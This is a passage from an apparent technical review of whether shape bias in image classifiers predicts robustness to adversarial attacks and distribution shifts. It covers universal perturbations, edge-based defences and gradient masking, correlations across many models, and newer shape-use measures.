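An attacker can also look for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on most photographs it is added to. Finding one is harder than designing a change for each image, but the attacker can prepare it once and reuse it. Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, built such patterns for the four networks of the 2019 study. They worked through batches of ImageNet test photographs and adjusted one shared change $\delta$ to raise the total loss, $\sum_i L(x_i + \delta)$. Their main $\ell_\infty$ budget was 10/255.

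Each pattern was tested on the network it was made against (a white-box attack, which uses that network's own gradients) and on the other networks (a transfer attack). The table gives the share of photographs misclassified, with the error on clean photographs in the top row.

| Pattern made against | ImageNet only | SIN only | SIN and ImageNet | Both, then ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9% | 39.8% | 25.4% | 23.3% |
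| ImageNet only | 92.5% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 81.9% |
| SIN only | 56.5% | 92.4% | 69.9% | 57.2% |
| SIN and ImageNet | 86.9% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 85.5% |
| Both, then ImageNet | 85.4% | 49.3% | 66.3% | 88.2% |

Every network fails against the adversarial pattern made for it. White-box accuracy is 7.5% for the ordinary network, 7.65% for the SIN-only network and 8.3% for the joint network, so a shape bias of 81% gave almost no protection. Co and colleagues conclude that stylised training changes which features are vulnerable but does not remove the vulnerability.

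The pattern made against the SIN-only network raises that network's error by 52.6 points. The pattern made against the ordinary network raises the SIN-only network's error by only 8.5 points, from 39.8% to 48.3%, so testing with that pattern alone would wrongly suggest that shape bias gives strong protection.

They also made one pattern for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, designed to push every photograph towards that class. Most of these succeeded on roughly 50% to 70% of photographs. For "police van", the success rate was 54.6% against the ordinary network, 68.1% against the SIN-only one and 41.1% against the joint one. Across all classes the joint network was slightly harder to steer than the other two, which again favours mixed training over the strongest shape bias.

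Co and colleagues then combined the ordinary, SIN-only and joint networks by averaging their class probabilities. The ensemble's accuracy was 76.0% on clean images and 20.4% under the worst pattern, the latter more than double that of any single network. But they had made all the patterns against individual networks, and didn't test a pattern optimised against the averaged probabilities, which an attacker who knew about the ensemble would use. The ensemble's 20.4% and the single networks' 8% therefore come from tests of different severity.

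### Classifying from extracted edges

A more direct way to make a network use shape is to give it only the edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (2023), a survey, describes two such systems by Sun and colleagues. EdgeNetRob runs an edge detector on the picture and trains a classifier on the result. EdgeGANRob also uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained to produce realistic pictures, to fill the edge map with new texture before classification. The survey reports that edge features can make a model more robust but significantly reduce clean accuracy. It gives no attack norm, perturbation budget or accuracy for either system, so the gains can't be compared with the PGD results above.

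Edge detection can protect a classifier against adversarial attacks. Suppose a detector marks an edge wherever brightness jumps by more than 20 levels. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by 4 levels (4/255) can change a jump by at most 8, so the detector's output stays the same where the jump is below 12 or above 28. This removes most of the faint changes that fool an ordinary network. However, the attacker can still control whether the detector marks an edge where the jump is between 12 and 28, and photographs of fur, grass or cloth contain many such jumps.

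The same step can make a defence look stronger than it is. A jump of 15 levels gives no edge, and neither does a jump of 15.1, so the slope of the detector's output is zero almost everywhere. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. When the gradient is zero, the image never changes, and the measured accuracy under attack equals the clean accuracy at any budget. The attack has failed to find changes that could still fool the model. Raising the jump from 15 to 23 would create an edge, and enough new edges could change the answer. EdgeGANRob's generator comes after the edge detector, so the detector would block the gradient there too.

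An adaptive evaluation deals with this by letting the attacker know the whole defence and change the attack to get round it. For a hard threshold, the attacker can keep the real detector when computing the network's answer but replace it with a smooth curve when computing the gradient, for example

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(j-20)/2}}$$

where $j$ is the jump in brightness. At $j = 15$ this curve slopes upward, which tells the attacker that a bigger jump would help to create an edge. The attacker can also skip gradients and query the model repeatedly, or build the attack on a similar network that has no hard threshold. A simple check catches many false results. With an unlimited budget an attacker can replace the picture with a different one, so accuracy should fall to about zero as the budget grows. If it levels off well above that, the attack is failing.

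A gain from an edge-based defence is hard to interpret without an evaluation of this kind. *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes two methods, one that adversarially trains a network on images with edges added and one that uses edges without adversarial training. The paper says it emphasises how edges can help "rather than exhaustively testing" against every attack, yet it concludes that shape is "the key to build robust models". Its tests are too limited to support that conclusion. Much of the first method's robustness could also come from the adversarial training.

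The tests on stylised networks are less exposed to this problem. A ResNet-50 has no hard threshold that would hide its gradient, and the PGD attacks and white-box patterns followed the gradients of the network under test. Gavrikov and Keuper call their test adaptive in the narrower sense that PGD makes new examples for each network, so a network can't do well by overfitting a fixed test set. Li and colleagues' own test used only the weaker fast gradient sign method.

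### Networks trained on a simulated infancy

The best result for a shape-biased network without adversarial training comes from the ResNet-50s that Lu and colleagues trained on images imitating an infant's developing sight. On ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, their balanced version had a shape bias of 0.83 against 0.34 for ordinary training. At the strongest setting of each white-box attack, accuracy rose as follows:

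| Attack | Ordinary training | Simulated infancy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 17% | 40% |
| Fast gradient method | 13% | 32% |
| PGD | 11% | 39% |

The fast gradient method is a single-step attack whose change to the image is measured in $\ell_2$. Lu and colleagues faded and blurred images only during training and tested on clear ones, so the attacker could compute the gradient without going through a processing step. Their comparison with ordinary training averages three runs of each method.

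These gains are much larger than those of the stylised networks, but the tests with PGD and the fast gradient sign method stop at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. An ordinary image file can't represent a change that small because it stores whole levels. The strongest of the paper's adversarially trained comparison networks was trained against 4/255, nearly 16 times as much. The fast gradient method goes up to 0.3, but that is an $\ell_2$ length, a tenth of the budget that Chen and colleagues used, and the attack takes only one step. The results therefore don't show how the infancy-trained networks would fare at the budgets that adversarial training normally targets. These networks beat the adversarially trained ones on the paper's "black-box attacks", but those consist of random Gaussian, uniform and impulse noise. Such noise isn't aimed at a network's weaknesses,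 so the tests measure resistance to corruption.

The strongest evidence here that shape matters is that resistance to attack rose with shape bias across the three versions of the training, which had shape biases of 0.70, 0.83 and 0.90 on ecoset. However, the same training settings controlled both. When Lu and colleagues trained networks on each part of the simulated infancy separately, reduced contrast gave the most resistance to attack and the largest rise in shape bias. They imitate poor contrast vision by deleting the weakest frequency components of each image, so the network learns early on from images without faint signals. Small adversarial changes are also faint signals, and the network could learn to ignore them whether or not it relies on shape.

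## Correlations between shape bias and robustness across many models

Lu and colleagues raised shape bias and resistance to attack together by simulating infancy, but they compared only a few networks with closely related settings. If shape bias makes classifiers robust in general, the two should also rise together across large collections of models that different teams trained for different purposes. Results from several such collections seem to conflict. Across 624 models of many designs, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to follow shape more often, but across 48 models of a single design, the most accurate follow shape least.

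### Forty-eight versions of ResNet-50

Gavrikov and Keuper chose 48 models that all use the ResNet-50 architecture with the same activation function, because a network's design can affect both which cues it uses and how robust it is. They excluded models trained on images from outside ImageNet, because those images might resemble the test images. They also ran every test themselves with the same image preparation, after finding that some published scores came from test images prepared in different ways.

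The 48 networks differ only in how they were trained. Fifteen belong to an adversarial-training series with PGD budgets from zero upwards. Twelve were trained on altered images, such as AugMix images, images with added noise, and Li and colleagues' cue-conflict images. Ten used recent training recipes, which raise the same design's accuracy from the original 76% to between 78% and 80%. Six were first trained with contrastive learning, which teaches a network without labels to represent altered copies of the same picture similarly, and then on ImageNet's labels. The rest are the three stylised networks from 2019, a network whose convolutional filters kept their random starting values, and an ordinary baseline.

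Gavrikov and Keuper averaged accuracy within four groups of tests:

- Ordinary accuracy covers ImageNet's test photographs, a newer test set collected in the same way (ImageNetV2), and the original photographs with corrected labels.
- Corruption and difficulty covers ImageNet-C, a second set with ten further corruptions, and ImageNet-A.
- Changed depiction covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and stylised photographs.
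- Attack covers 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.5/255.

The clearest trend was that ordinary accuracy fell as shape bias rose. Gavrikov and Keuper saw no significant outliers and wondered whether a strongly shape-biased network can do well on ImageNet without extra data. A moderately shape-biased one seems able to, since one of their own networks, trained with AugMix and DeepAugment (two methods of distorting training images), has a shape bias of 52% and an ImageNet accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 21% and 76.2% for the baseline.

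Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on changed depiction but not significantly with the other robustness scores. The table compares six networks, three with a shape bias near 20% and three near 50%.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.2% | 41.1% | 36.2% | 18.4% |
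| PixMix (blends in synthetic pictures) | 23% | 77.4% | 51.9% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Recent recipe (timm B1K) | 19% | 79.2% | 51.6% | 43.0% | 33.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 52% | 75.8% | 59.5% | 46.8% | 40.4% |
| Noisy images | 51% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 36.6% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 2/255 | 54% | 69.1% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 65.3% |

The three networks near 50% shape bias differ by 22 points on ImageNet-C and 25 points under attack, so shape bias is a poor predictor of performance on either test. The best evidence for the shape hypothesis is the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which scores highest of the 48 on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but its training also exposed it to an unusually wide variety of distortions, which could explain those scores.

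The correlation with changed depiction is partly circular. Stylised photographs make up a third of that group's average, and the two networks whose final stage of training included stylised images score about 91% on them, against 37% for the baseline. On the group's other two tests, these networks beat the baseline by only four to six points. The recipe-trained network in the table has a shape bias of 19%, but it beats the network trained only on stylised images, which has a shape bias of 81%, by 43.0% to 40.2% on ImageNet-R and 31.2% to 30.1% on ImageNet-Sketch.

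### The inverted U among adversarially trained networks

In adversarially trained networks, by contrast, shape bias kept rising as the attack budget used in training grew, but accuracy on images with changed depiction and accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The table gives the group averages for the networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with a zero-budget network as the starting point.

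| Training budget | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy | Corruption and difficulty | Changed depiction | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 76.1% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 37% | 73.2% | 27.5% | 36.0% | 65.1% |
| 1/255 | 45% | 71.6% | 26.9% | 36.5% | 66.4% |
| 2/255 | 54% | 69.3% | 26.2% | 36.1% | 65.3% |
| 4/255 | 62% | 64.7% | 24.2% | 34.7% | 61.2% |
| 8/255 | 72% | 56.1% | 20.9% | 31.1% | 52.6% |

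Gavrikov and Keuper observed that the networks that scored best on changed depiction and under adversarial attack had a shape bias near 50%. They suggested that balancing shape and texture may work best for adversarial robustness, but warned that the correlation could be spurious because all the top performers under attack were adversarially trained.

The shape bias at which accuracy under attack peaks probably depends on the strength of the attack. The test budget was 0.5/255, which is small for a network trained at 8/255. That network kept 96% of its ImageNet accuracy under the attack, compared with 92% for the network trained at 1/255. It scored lower only because its accuracy on clean photographs, which caps its accuracy under attack, was 54.5%. A stronger attack would hurt the networks trained at small budgets more and would probably move the peak towards larger training budgets and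 higher shape bias. A shape bias of 50% therefore isn't necessarily a natural optimum.

The gain on changed depiction was also uneven. Accuracy rose by about five points on ImageNet-R and by more than ten on stylised photographs at the best budgets, but never by more than 1.2 points on sketches, where the stability argument predicts the largest gain.

### Fine detail and vision transformers

Gavrikov and Keuper also measured how much accuracy each network kept when a filter removed either the broad patterns or the fine detail from test photographs. A network that keeps more accuracy on fine detail alone has a stronger high-frequency bias. This bias had a moderate to strong positive correlation with scores on every group of tests except adversarial attack, where the correlation was negative. Scores rose sharply as networks began to recognise some images from fine detail, then levelled off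 or fell.

Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognised only about 9% of images from fine detail alone. Gavrikov and Keuper warned that such networks may have learned quirks of the dataset instead of better features, although they thought it unlikely that so many different test sets would share the same quirks. A preference for broad patterns is related to shape bias but distinct from it. The two had a rank correlation of 0.66, with large exceptions. For example, the network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81% but kept less accuracy on broad patterns than the ordinary baseline did.

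An appendix repeats the comparison for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with patches 16 pixels wide. These models were also trained only on ImageNet, using five approaches that include contrastive learning and learning to fill in hidden parts of an image. Gavrikov and Keuper describe the scatterplots as "in line with" those for ResNet-50 but give no correlation coefficients, so the appendix is weak evidence that the pattern extends beyond CNNs. It provides no evidence about transformers trained on hundreds of millions of images, because the collection excludes them.

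### Models with different designs and more data

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) instead compared 52 models that differed in architecture, training method and training data. It tested them on the 17 image sets that later studies of augmentation and adversarial training also used. The models included 24 ordinary CNNs, eight that learned without labels, five adversarially trained ResNet-50s and five vision transformers. Several had trained on far more than ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, including CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match 400 million images with their captions.

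Adding data had the largest effect on robustness. The table gives each model's average accuracy over the 17 sets.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50 variant (BiT-M) | 14 million | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 67.7% |
| Vision transformer, large | 1.3 million | 70.6% |
| Vision transformer, large | 14 million | 73.3% |
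| CLIP, vision transformer | 400 million | 70.8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million | 82.9% |

Geirhos and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much a model's design (CNN or transformer), training data (ImageNet or more) and objective (with or without labels) each contributed to its robustness. Training on more data had a very strong effect ($p = 4.65 \times 10^{-9}$). Design made no significant difference by itself, though it changed how much the extra data helped. The regression accounted for 58% of the variation in robustness between models without using shape bias. They cautioned that a linear regression captures only linear effects and that this one fitted the accuracy data imperfectly.

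In a separate measurement of shape bias, most of the vision transformers followed shape more often than most ordinary CNNs, and they were also more robust. Among the adversarially trained ResNet-50s, shape bias rose with every increase in the training budget, but average accuracy on the 17 sets rose only from 54.5% at a budget of zero to 55.1% at 0.5, then fell to 50.1% at 5. A 90-degree rotation lowered these networks' accuracy by as much as 50%. So among the 52 models, one group has both high shape bias and high robustness, while in another, robustness mostly falls as shape bias rises.

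CLIP's robustness is hard to trace to one ingredient. To test whether better labels explained it, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This network was no more robust than an ordinary one. A CLIP model built on a ResNet-50 instead of a transformer also did poorly on the 17 datasets. They concluded that CLIP's training objective and its design matter in combination.

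As in Golpayegani and colleagues' style sets, the cue-conflict images are part of the 17-set average, so following shape more often raises the average slightly by definition. In *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, for example, training with silhouettes raised shape bias and significantly improved average accuracy over all 17 sets, but part of that improvement could come from the cue-conflict set.

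### Shape bias and accuracy in 624 models

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) covers the largest collection of models, 624 CNNs and vision transformers with ImageNet accuracies from about 60% to 90%. It reports a Pearson correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and accuracy, which means a linear fit on one explains about a fifth of the variance in the other. The result extends what Hermann and colleagues had seen in 16 high-performing models.

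They also estimated how many units in each network's second-to-last layer encode shape and how many encode texture. To do this, they showed the network pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, or the same texture but different shapes, and measured how closely each unit's responses to the two images agreed. The number of shape units as a fraction of shape and texture units combined had a correlation of 0.57 with ImageNet accuracy and 0.66 with shape bias on cue-conflict images, even though the two shape measures used different images.

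The correlation between shape bias and accuracy varied between model families. It was strong among the ResNeXt CNNs (0.78) and not significant among the ViT transformers (0.22). Oliveira and colleagues concluded that training for accuracy naturally raises shape bias, so training specifically for shape bias may be unnecessary for many model designs.

Their most striking example is a Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which had both the highest ImageNet accuracy and a shape bias above 60%. They describe it as trained solely for ImageNet performance. But Geirhos and colleagues list it among models trained on 300 million images, so its high shape bias may come from the extra data rather than from training for accuracy.

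Oliveira and colleagues didn't test robustness, and they say that how shape bias affects it is still not clearly understood. They also took each model's ImageNet accuracy from published reports, a practice that Gavrikov and Keuper criticise because test conditions vary. Errors of about a point would matter little across a collection that spans 30 points, but could matter within a family of similar models.

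### How pooling models can reverse a trend

The 48-model and 624-model results don't contradict each other, because shape bias varies for different reasons in the two collections. The most shape-biased of the 48 ResNet-50s were trained adversarially or on stylised images, and both methods lower ordinary accuracy. The 624 models also differ in size, design and training data. A larger model trained on more data may be both more accurate and more shape-biased without either trait causing the other.

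A third factor of this kind, called a confounder, can strengthen a correlation, hide it or reverse its direction. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of three models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 300 times as many images.

| Model | Training data | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | ImageNet | 15% | 42% |
| A2 | ImageNet | 20% | 40% |
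| A3 | ImageNet | 25% | 38% |
| B1 | 300 times more | 35% | 62% |
| B2 | 300 times more | 40% | 60% |
| B3 | 300 times more | 45% | 58% |

Within each group, accuracy is 0.4 points lower for each extra point of shape bias. In a straight line fitted to all six models, accuracy is instead 0.8 points higher for each extra point. Someone who saw only the pooled results might try to make A3 more robust by raising its shape bias, even though the gap between A3 and the B models comes from their training data.

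Training method can confound the correlation even among models with the same architecture and training data. Gavrikov and Keuper's published scores contain opposite trends in two groups of ResNet-50s. Among the 15 networks in the adversarial-training series, the rank correlation between shape bias and ImageNet-C accuracy is about −0.9. Among the 12 networks trained on altered images, it is 0.60 (two-sided p ≈ 0.04). The positive trend gives some support to the 2019 claim, but heavier image distortion during training could both increase shape bias by hiding texture and prepare a network for corruptions.

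The same caution applies to the drop in clean accuracy as shape bias rises. Adversarial training raises shape bias and lowers clean accuracy, so the 14 networks trained with a perturbation budget above zero would pull the overall trend downwards even if relying on shape did not itself reduce accuracy. Among the 12 networks trained on altered images, the rank correlation between shape bias and ImageNet accuracy is only −0.15.

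Training data is a likely confounder when the models being compared were trained on different data, but more data doesn't always raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on an extra 100 million unlabeled images. It generally did better than the ordinary baseline on their tests, but its shape bias on cue-conflict images was the same, 21%.

### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

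Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a way to deal with one confounder, ordinary accuracy. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They focused mainly on natural shifts, meaning new, unaltered photographs such as those in ImageNetV2 or in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

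Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model gets more shifted images right but loses much more accuracy. To judge whether a model is unusually robust, Taori and colleagues first fitted a trend line through 78 models with no special robustness training. The line predicts accuracy on shifted images, $\beta(x)$, from accuracy $x$ on ordinary ones. They fitted it after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. A model's effective robustness is its distance above the line:

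$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on ordinary images and $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted ones. A model can have positive effective robustness only because a method lowered its ordinary accuracy more than its shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy from the same model without the method. A useful method should have positive values for both.

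Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly ($r^2 = 1.00$) and accuracy on ObjectNet nearly as well ($r^2 = 0.95$). Changing the architecture added little robustness beyond what the gain in ordinary accuracy predicted. A design that raises both accuracy and shape bias will therefore look more robust on these tests even if the shape bias contributes nothing.

Oliveira and colleagues found a correlation of 0.45 between shape bias and accuracy. Gavrikov and Keuper found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between ImageNet accuracy and the other benchmarks, excluding stylised images and PGD. If both figures held in one collection of models and shape bias were linked to robustness only through accuracy, the expected correlation between shape bias and robustness would be their product, $0.45 \times 0.79 \approx 0.36$. This is only a guide, because the two figures come from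 different collections and are different kinds of correlation. But a correlation of that size in a mixed collection would not be evidence that shape bias improves robustness.

Extra training data was the main exception to the trend line, but its effect was small and inconsistent. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for models trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.23 for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images. When Taori and colleagues cut the training set to as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same.

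Robustness to artificial changes hardly carried over to natural ones. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Even if a higher shape bias protected against noise, that wouldn't be a reason to expect better results on new photographs.

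Pictures in other styles are the most favourable case for adversarially trained networks. One network trained with PGD and a change to its architecture had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7 points, so it recognised more renditions than its ordinary counterpart. This agrees with the rise in ImageNet-R accuracy at modest budgets in Gavrikov and Keuper's data. However, Taori and colleagues didn't measure shape bias, so their results don't show whether the networks that gained most also followed shape most often.

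The same approach clarifies some of the results on ImageNet-A, where Gavrikov and Keuper found that only strongly texture-biased networks improved much. They suggested that some texture bias may be necessary to do well on these photographs. But ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it, as Taori and colleagues found, while the scores of more accurate models rise steeply with accuracy. The texture-biased networks that improved most are also the most accurate of the 48, so their accuracy may fully explain the improvement.

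### What correlations can and cannot settle

Gavrikov and Keuper are cautious about causes in general, and they also point out that their adversarially trained networks are very similar, since all used the same settings except for the attack. A trend among these networks might reflect those settings. They also acknowledge that shape bias might help in combination with something else, or be useful for other reasons, such as making a model's decisions easier to interpret.

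Even without establishing causes, individual models show that a high shape bias is neither necessary nor sufficient for better accuracy on ImageNet-C. The recipe-trained network with a shape bias of 19% was 10.5 points more accurate than the baseline, while the 2019 network trained only on stylised images was no better than an ordinary one despite its high shape bias. For someone choosing between finished models, the cue-conflict score is therefore a poor substitute for testing them on the images they will face.

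It is much harder to tell whether raising the shape bias of a particular network would make it more robust. Holding other factors constant can even hide a real effect. Suppose extra data made models robust by teaching them to recognise shapes. Comparing only models trained on the same amount of data would then remove much of the relevant variation in shape bias, and the correlation could disappear. Experiments that change one part of training, such as those with edge maps, come closer to answering the question.

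A weak correlation can also result from a poor measurement. If random error affects the scores, the correlation that researchers observe is roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the shares of the variation in each score that reflect real differences between models. If only half of the variation in shape bias were real and the robustness scores were exact, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.42.

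Kim and colleagues question the cue-conflict score and attribute some of the conflict between earlier studies to it. They note that the score, a ratio, hides how well a model recognises either cue, and they criticise the usual practice of limiting the answers to a few broad categories. When they let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all 1,000 labels, the networks named the shape on an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the limited answers, the averages were 20% and 30%. Much of the apparent shape recognition therefore depends on how researchers restrict the answers, and a correlation that uses this ratio could miss a real link between recognising shapes and being robust.

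## Whether other measures of shape use predict robustness better

If shape bias and robustness correlate weakly because the cue-conflict test measures shape use badly, a better test should predict robustness more accurately. Several groups published replacement tests in 2025 and 2026. Most of these tests measure how well a network recognises shapes without competing cues, rather than which cue it follows when cues conflict.

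### Faults in the cue-conflict images

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. They also disagreed with one another about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.29. If people often can't tell which texture an image contains, a shape answer may only mean that the shape was easier to make out. In other images the shape is harder to make out. In one of a keyboard with elephant skin, for example, the keyboard is almost impossible to see.

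Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, showed how much the shape bias score depends on the background. The usual images spread the texture over the whole picture. Confining it to the object's outline raised shape bias substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, the rise was about as large as stylised training produces on the usual images, even though the networks were unchanged. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* makes the related criticism that texture in the background gives a network more evidence for the texture's class than for the shape's.

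### Separate images for shape and texture

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification*, avoided the conflict by making two versions of each photograph, one that keeps mainly shape and one that keeps mainly texture. For the shape version they used edge-enhancing diffusion, which repeatedly spreads each pixel's colour to its neighbours. Colour spreads along an edge at full speed, but across it at a fraction

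$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + |\nabla u|^2/\kappa^2}}$$

of that speed. Here $|\nabla u|$ is the steepness of the brightness change after slight blurring, and $\kappa$ is a constant, set to 1/15. Where the steepness equals $\kappa$, colour crosses at 71% of full speed, and at three times $\kappa$ it crosses at 32%. After 16,384 steps, fur and grain have mostly faded and the main contours remain.

For the texture version, they picked 32 random points and assigned every pixel to the nearest one, which divides the picture into 32 irregular cells. They then filled each cell with a piece from a random place in the same photograph. A network's accuracy on the shape images ($Q_S$), the texture images ($Q_T$) and the originals ($Q_O$) gives two scores:

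$$S = \frac{Q_S/s}{Q_S/s + Q_T/t}, \qquad R = \frac{Q_S + Q_T}{2\,Q_O}$$

$S$ is a new measure of shape bias. The constants $s$ and $t$ are the average accuracies of all the tested networks on the two kinds of image, so a network's $S$ depends partly on which other networks were tested. $R$ measures how much accuracy a network keeps, on average, when it has only one of the two cues, regardless of which cue it prefers.

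The researchers tested 43 classifiers on 1,200 images from the 16 categories of the cue-conflict test. Thirteen were CNNs, 11 were vision transformers, seven combined both designs, and 12 had learned to match images with text. They measured robustness with five distortions (lower contrast, high-pass filtering, low-pass filtering, noise and phase noise) and averaged the accuracy that remained. Six of the models show how the measures can disagree:

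| Model | Shape images | Texture images | Cue-conflict shape bias | $R$ | Accuracy left after distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02 (transformer) | 92.1% | 98.8% | 54.2% | 0.957 | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 83.8% | 96.9% | 34.8% | 0.907 | 78.4% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 79.9% | 75.8% | 56.4% | 0.801 | 69.6% |
| FLAVA (image and text) | 75.2% | 60.5% | 53.0% | 0.711 | 66.6% |
| ResNet-101 (CNN) | 32.6% | 84.8% | 18.1% | 0.593 | 66.5% |
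| VGG-19 (CNN) | 22.8% | 77.4% | 12.4% | 0.510 | 51.0% |

ConvNeXt follows shape much less often than CLIP on cue-conflict images, but it recognises both shape and texture images better and keeps almost nine points more accuracy under distortion. Recognising shape well isn't enough for robustness either, since FLAVA recognises more than twice as many shape images as ResNet-101 but is no more robust.

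Across the 43 classifiers, the new shape bias $S$ had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the cue-conflict score, so the two measures rank the models similarly by how strongly they prefer shape. The next table gives each measure's rank correlation with robustness for these classifiers and for 23 segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. The segmentation networks were tested on Cityscapes and on ADE20k, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes.

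| Measure | Classifiers | Cityscapes | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-conflict shape bias | 0.793 | — | — |
| New shape bias, $S$ | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.649 |
| Performance on shape images | 0.887 | 0.762 | 0.846 |
| $R$ | 0.951 | 0.473 | 0.479 |
| Performance on original images | — | 0.504 | 0.719 |

Although it was measured on cleaner images, the new shape bias predicted the classifiers' robustness worse than the cue-conflict score did. Its correlation with robustness also depended on how the researchers made the texture images. When they shuffled diamond-shaped tiles instead of irregular cells and kept the shape images the same, the correlation was −0.517.

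$R$ predicted robustness best for classifiers, and it weights texture and shape equally. Adding the texture images to the shape images raised the correlation from 0.887 to 0.951, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks become robust by ceasing to use texture. $R$ did much worse in segmentation, while performance on the shape images predicted robustness well in all three cases.

$R$ succeeds partly because it predicts one kind of robustness from another. The shape and texture images are distorted photographs, and the robustness score is accuracy on other distorted photographs. Low-pass filtering, one of the five distortions, also removes fine texture much as the diffusion does. On Cityscapes, performance on shape images correlated at 0.898 with robustness to low-pass filtering but at −0.133 with robustness to high-pass filtering, which leaves only fine detail.

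### Anagram images

Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams, pictures cut into 16 square pieces that form a different animal when rearranged, for example a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. They made the anagrams with an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, the generator estimated the noise once for the current picture, with one animal as the target, and once for the rearranged picture, with the other animal as the target. The researchers put the second estimate back into the original order and added it to the first, so the picture developed towards both animals at once.

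They made 72 pairs from nine animals. The configural shape score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $f(x)$ is the network's answer for picture $x$, and $y$ is the correct animal. A network that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures and never get a pair right. Random guessing gets one pair in 81 right, or 1.2%.

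A network might still score well by using the seams where pieces meet rather than shape. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, which use only small patches of an image. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams help little.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. A ViT-B/16 transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which has the same design but was trained to match images with text, scored 77.8% with about the same ImageNet accuracy (75.0% against 76.4%). The best models came close to the human score. To study how the high scorers worked, the researchers limited which image patches could exchange information inside DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. Its score fell sharply when each patch in the middle layers could use only its close neighbours, but hardly changed when each could use only distant patches.

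The score also distinguishes between training methods that have similar results on the cue-conflict test. Stylised training, adversarial training and a technique that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer all raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on CSS. This suggests that these methods mostly change which cue a network follows and teach it little about how an object's parts fit together.

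Doshi and colleagues then compared how well CSS and shape bias predict four other results. Their version of shape bias adjusts for how accurately a model recognises shapes, so their figures don't apply exactly to the ordinary ratio.

| Test | Correlation with CSS | Correlation with shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under five kinds of noise | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Reliance on the object over its background | 0.76 | 0.32 |
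| Reliance on the alignment of wave patterns, which places edges | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Frequency-channel test of Subramanian and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.55 |

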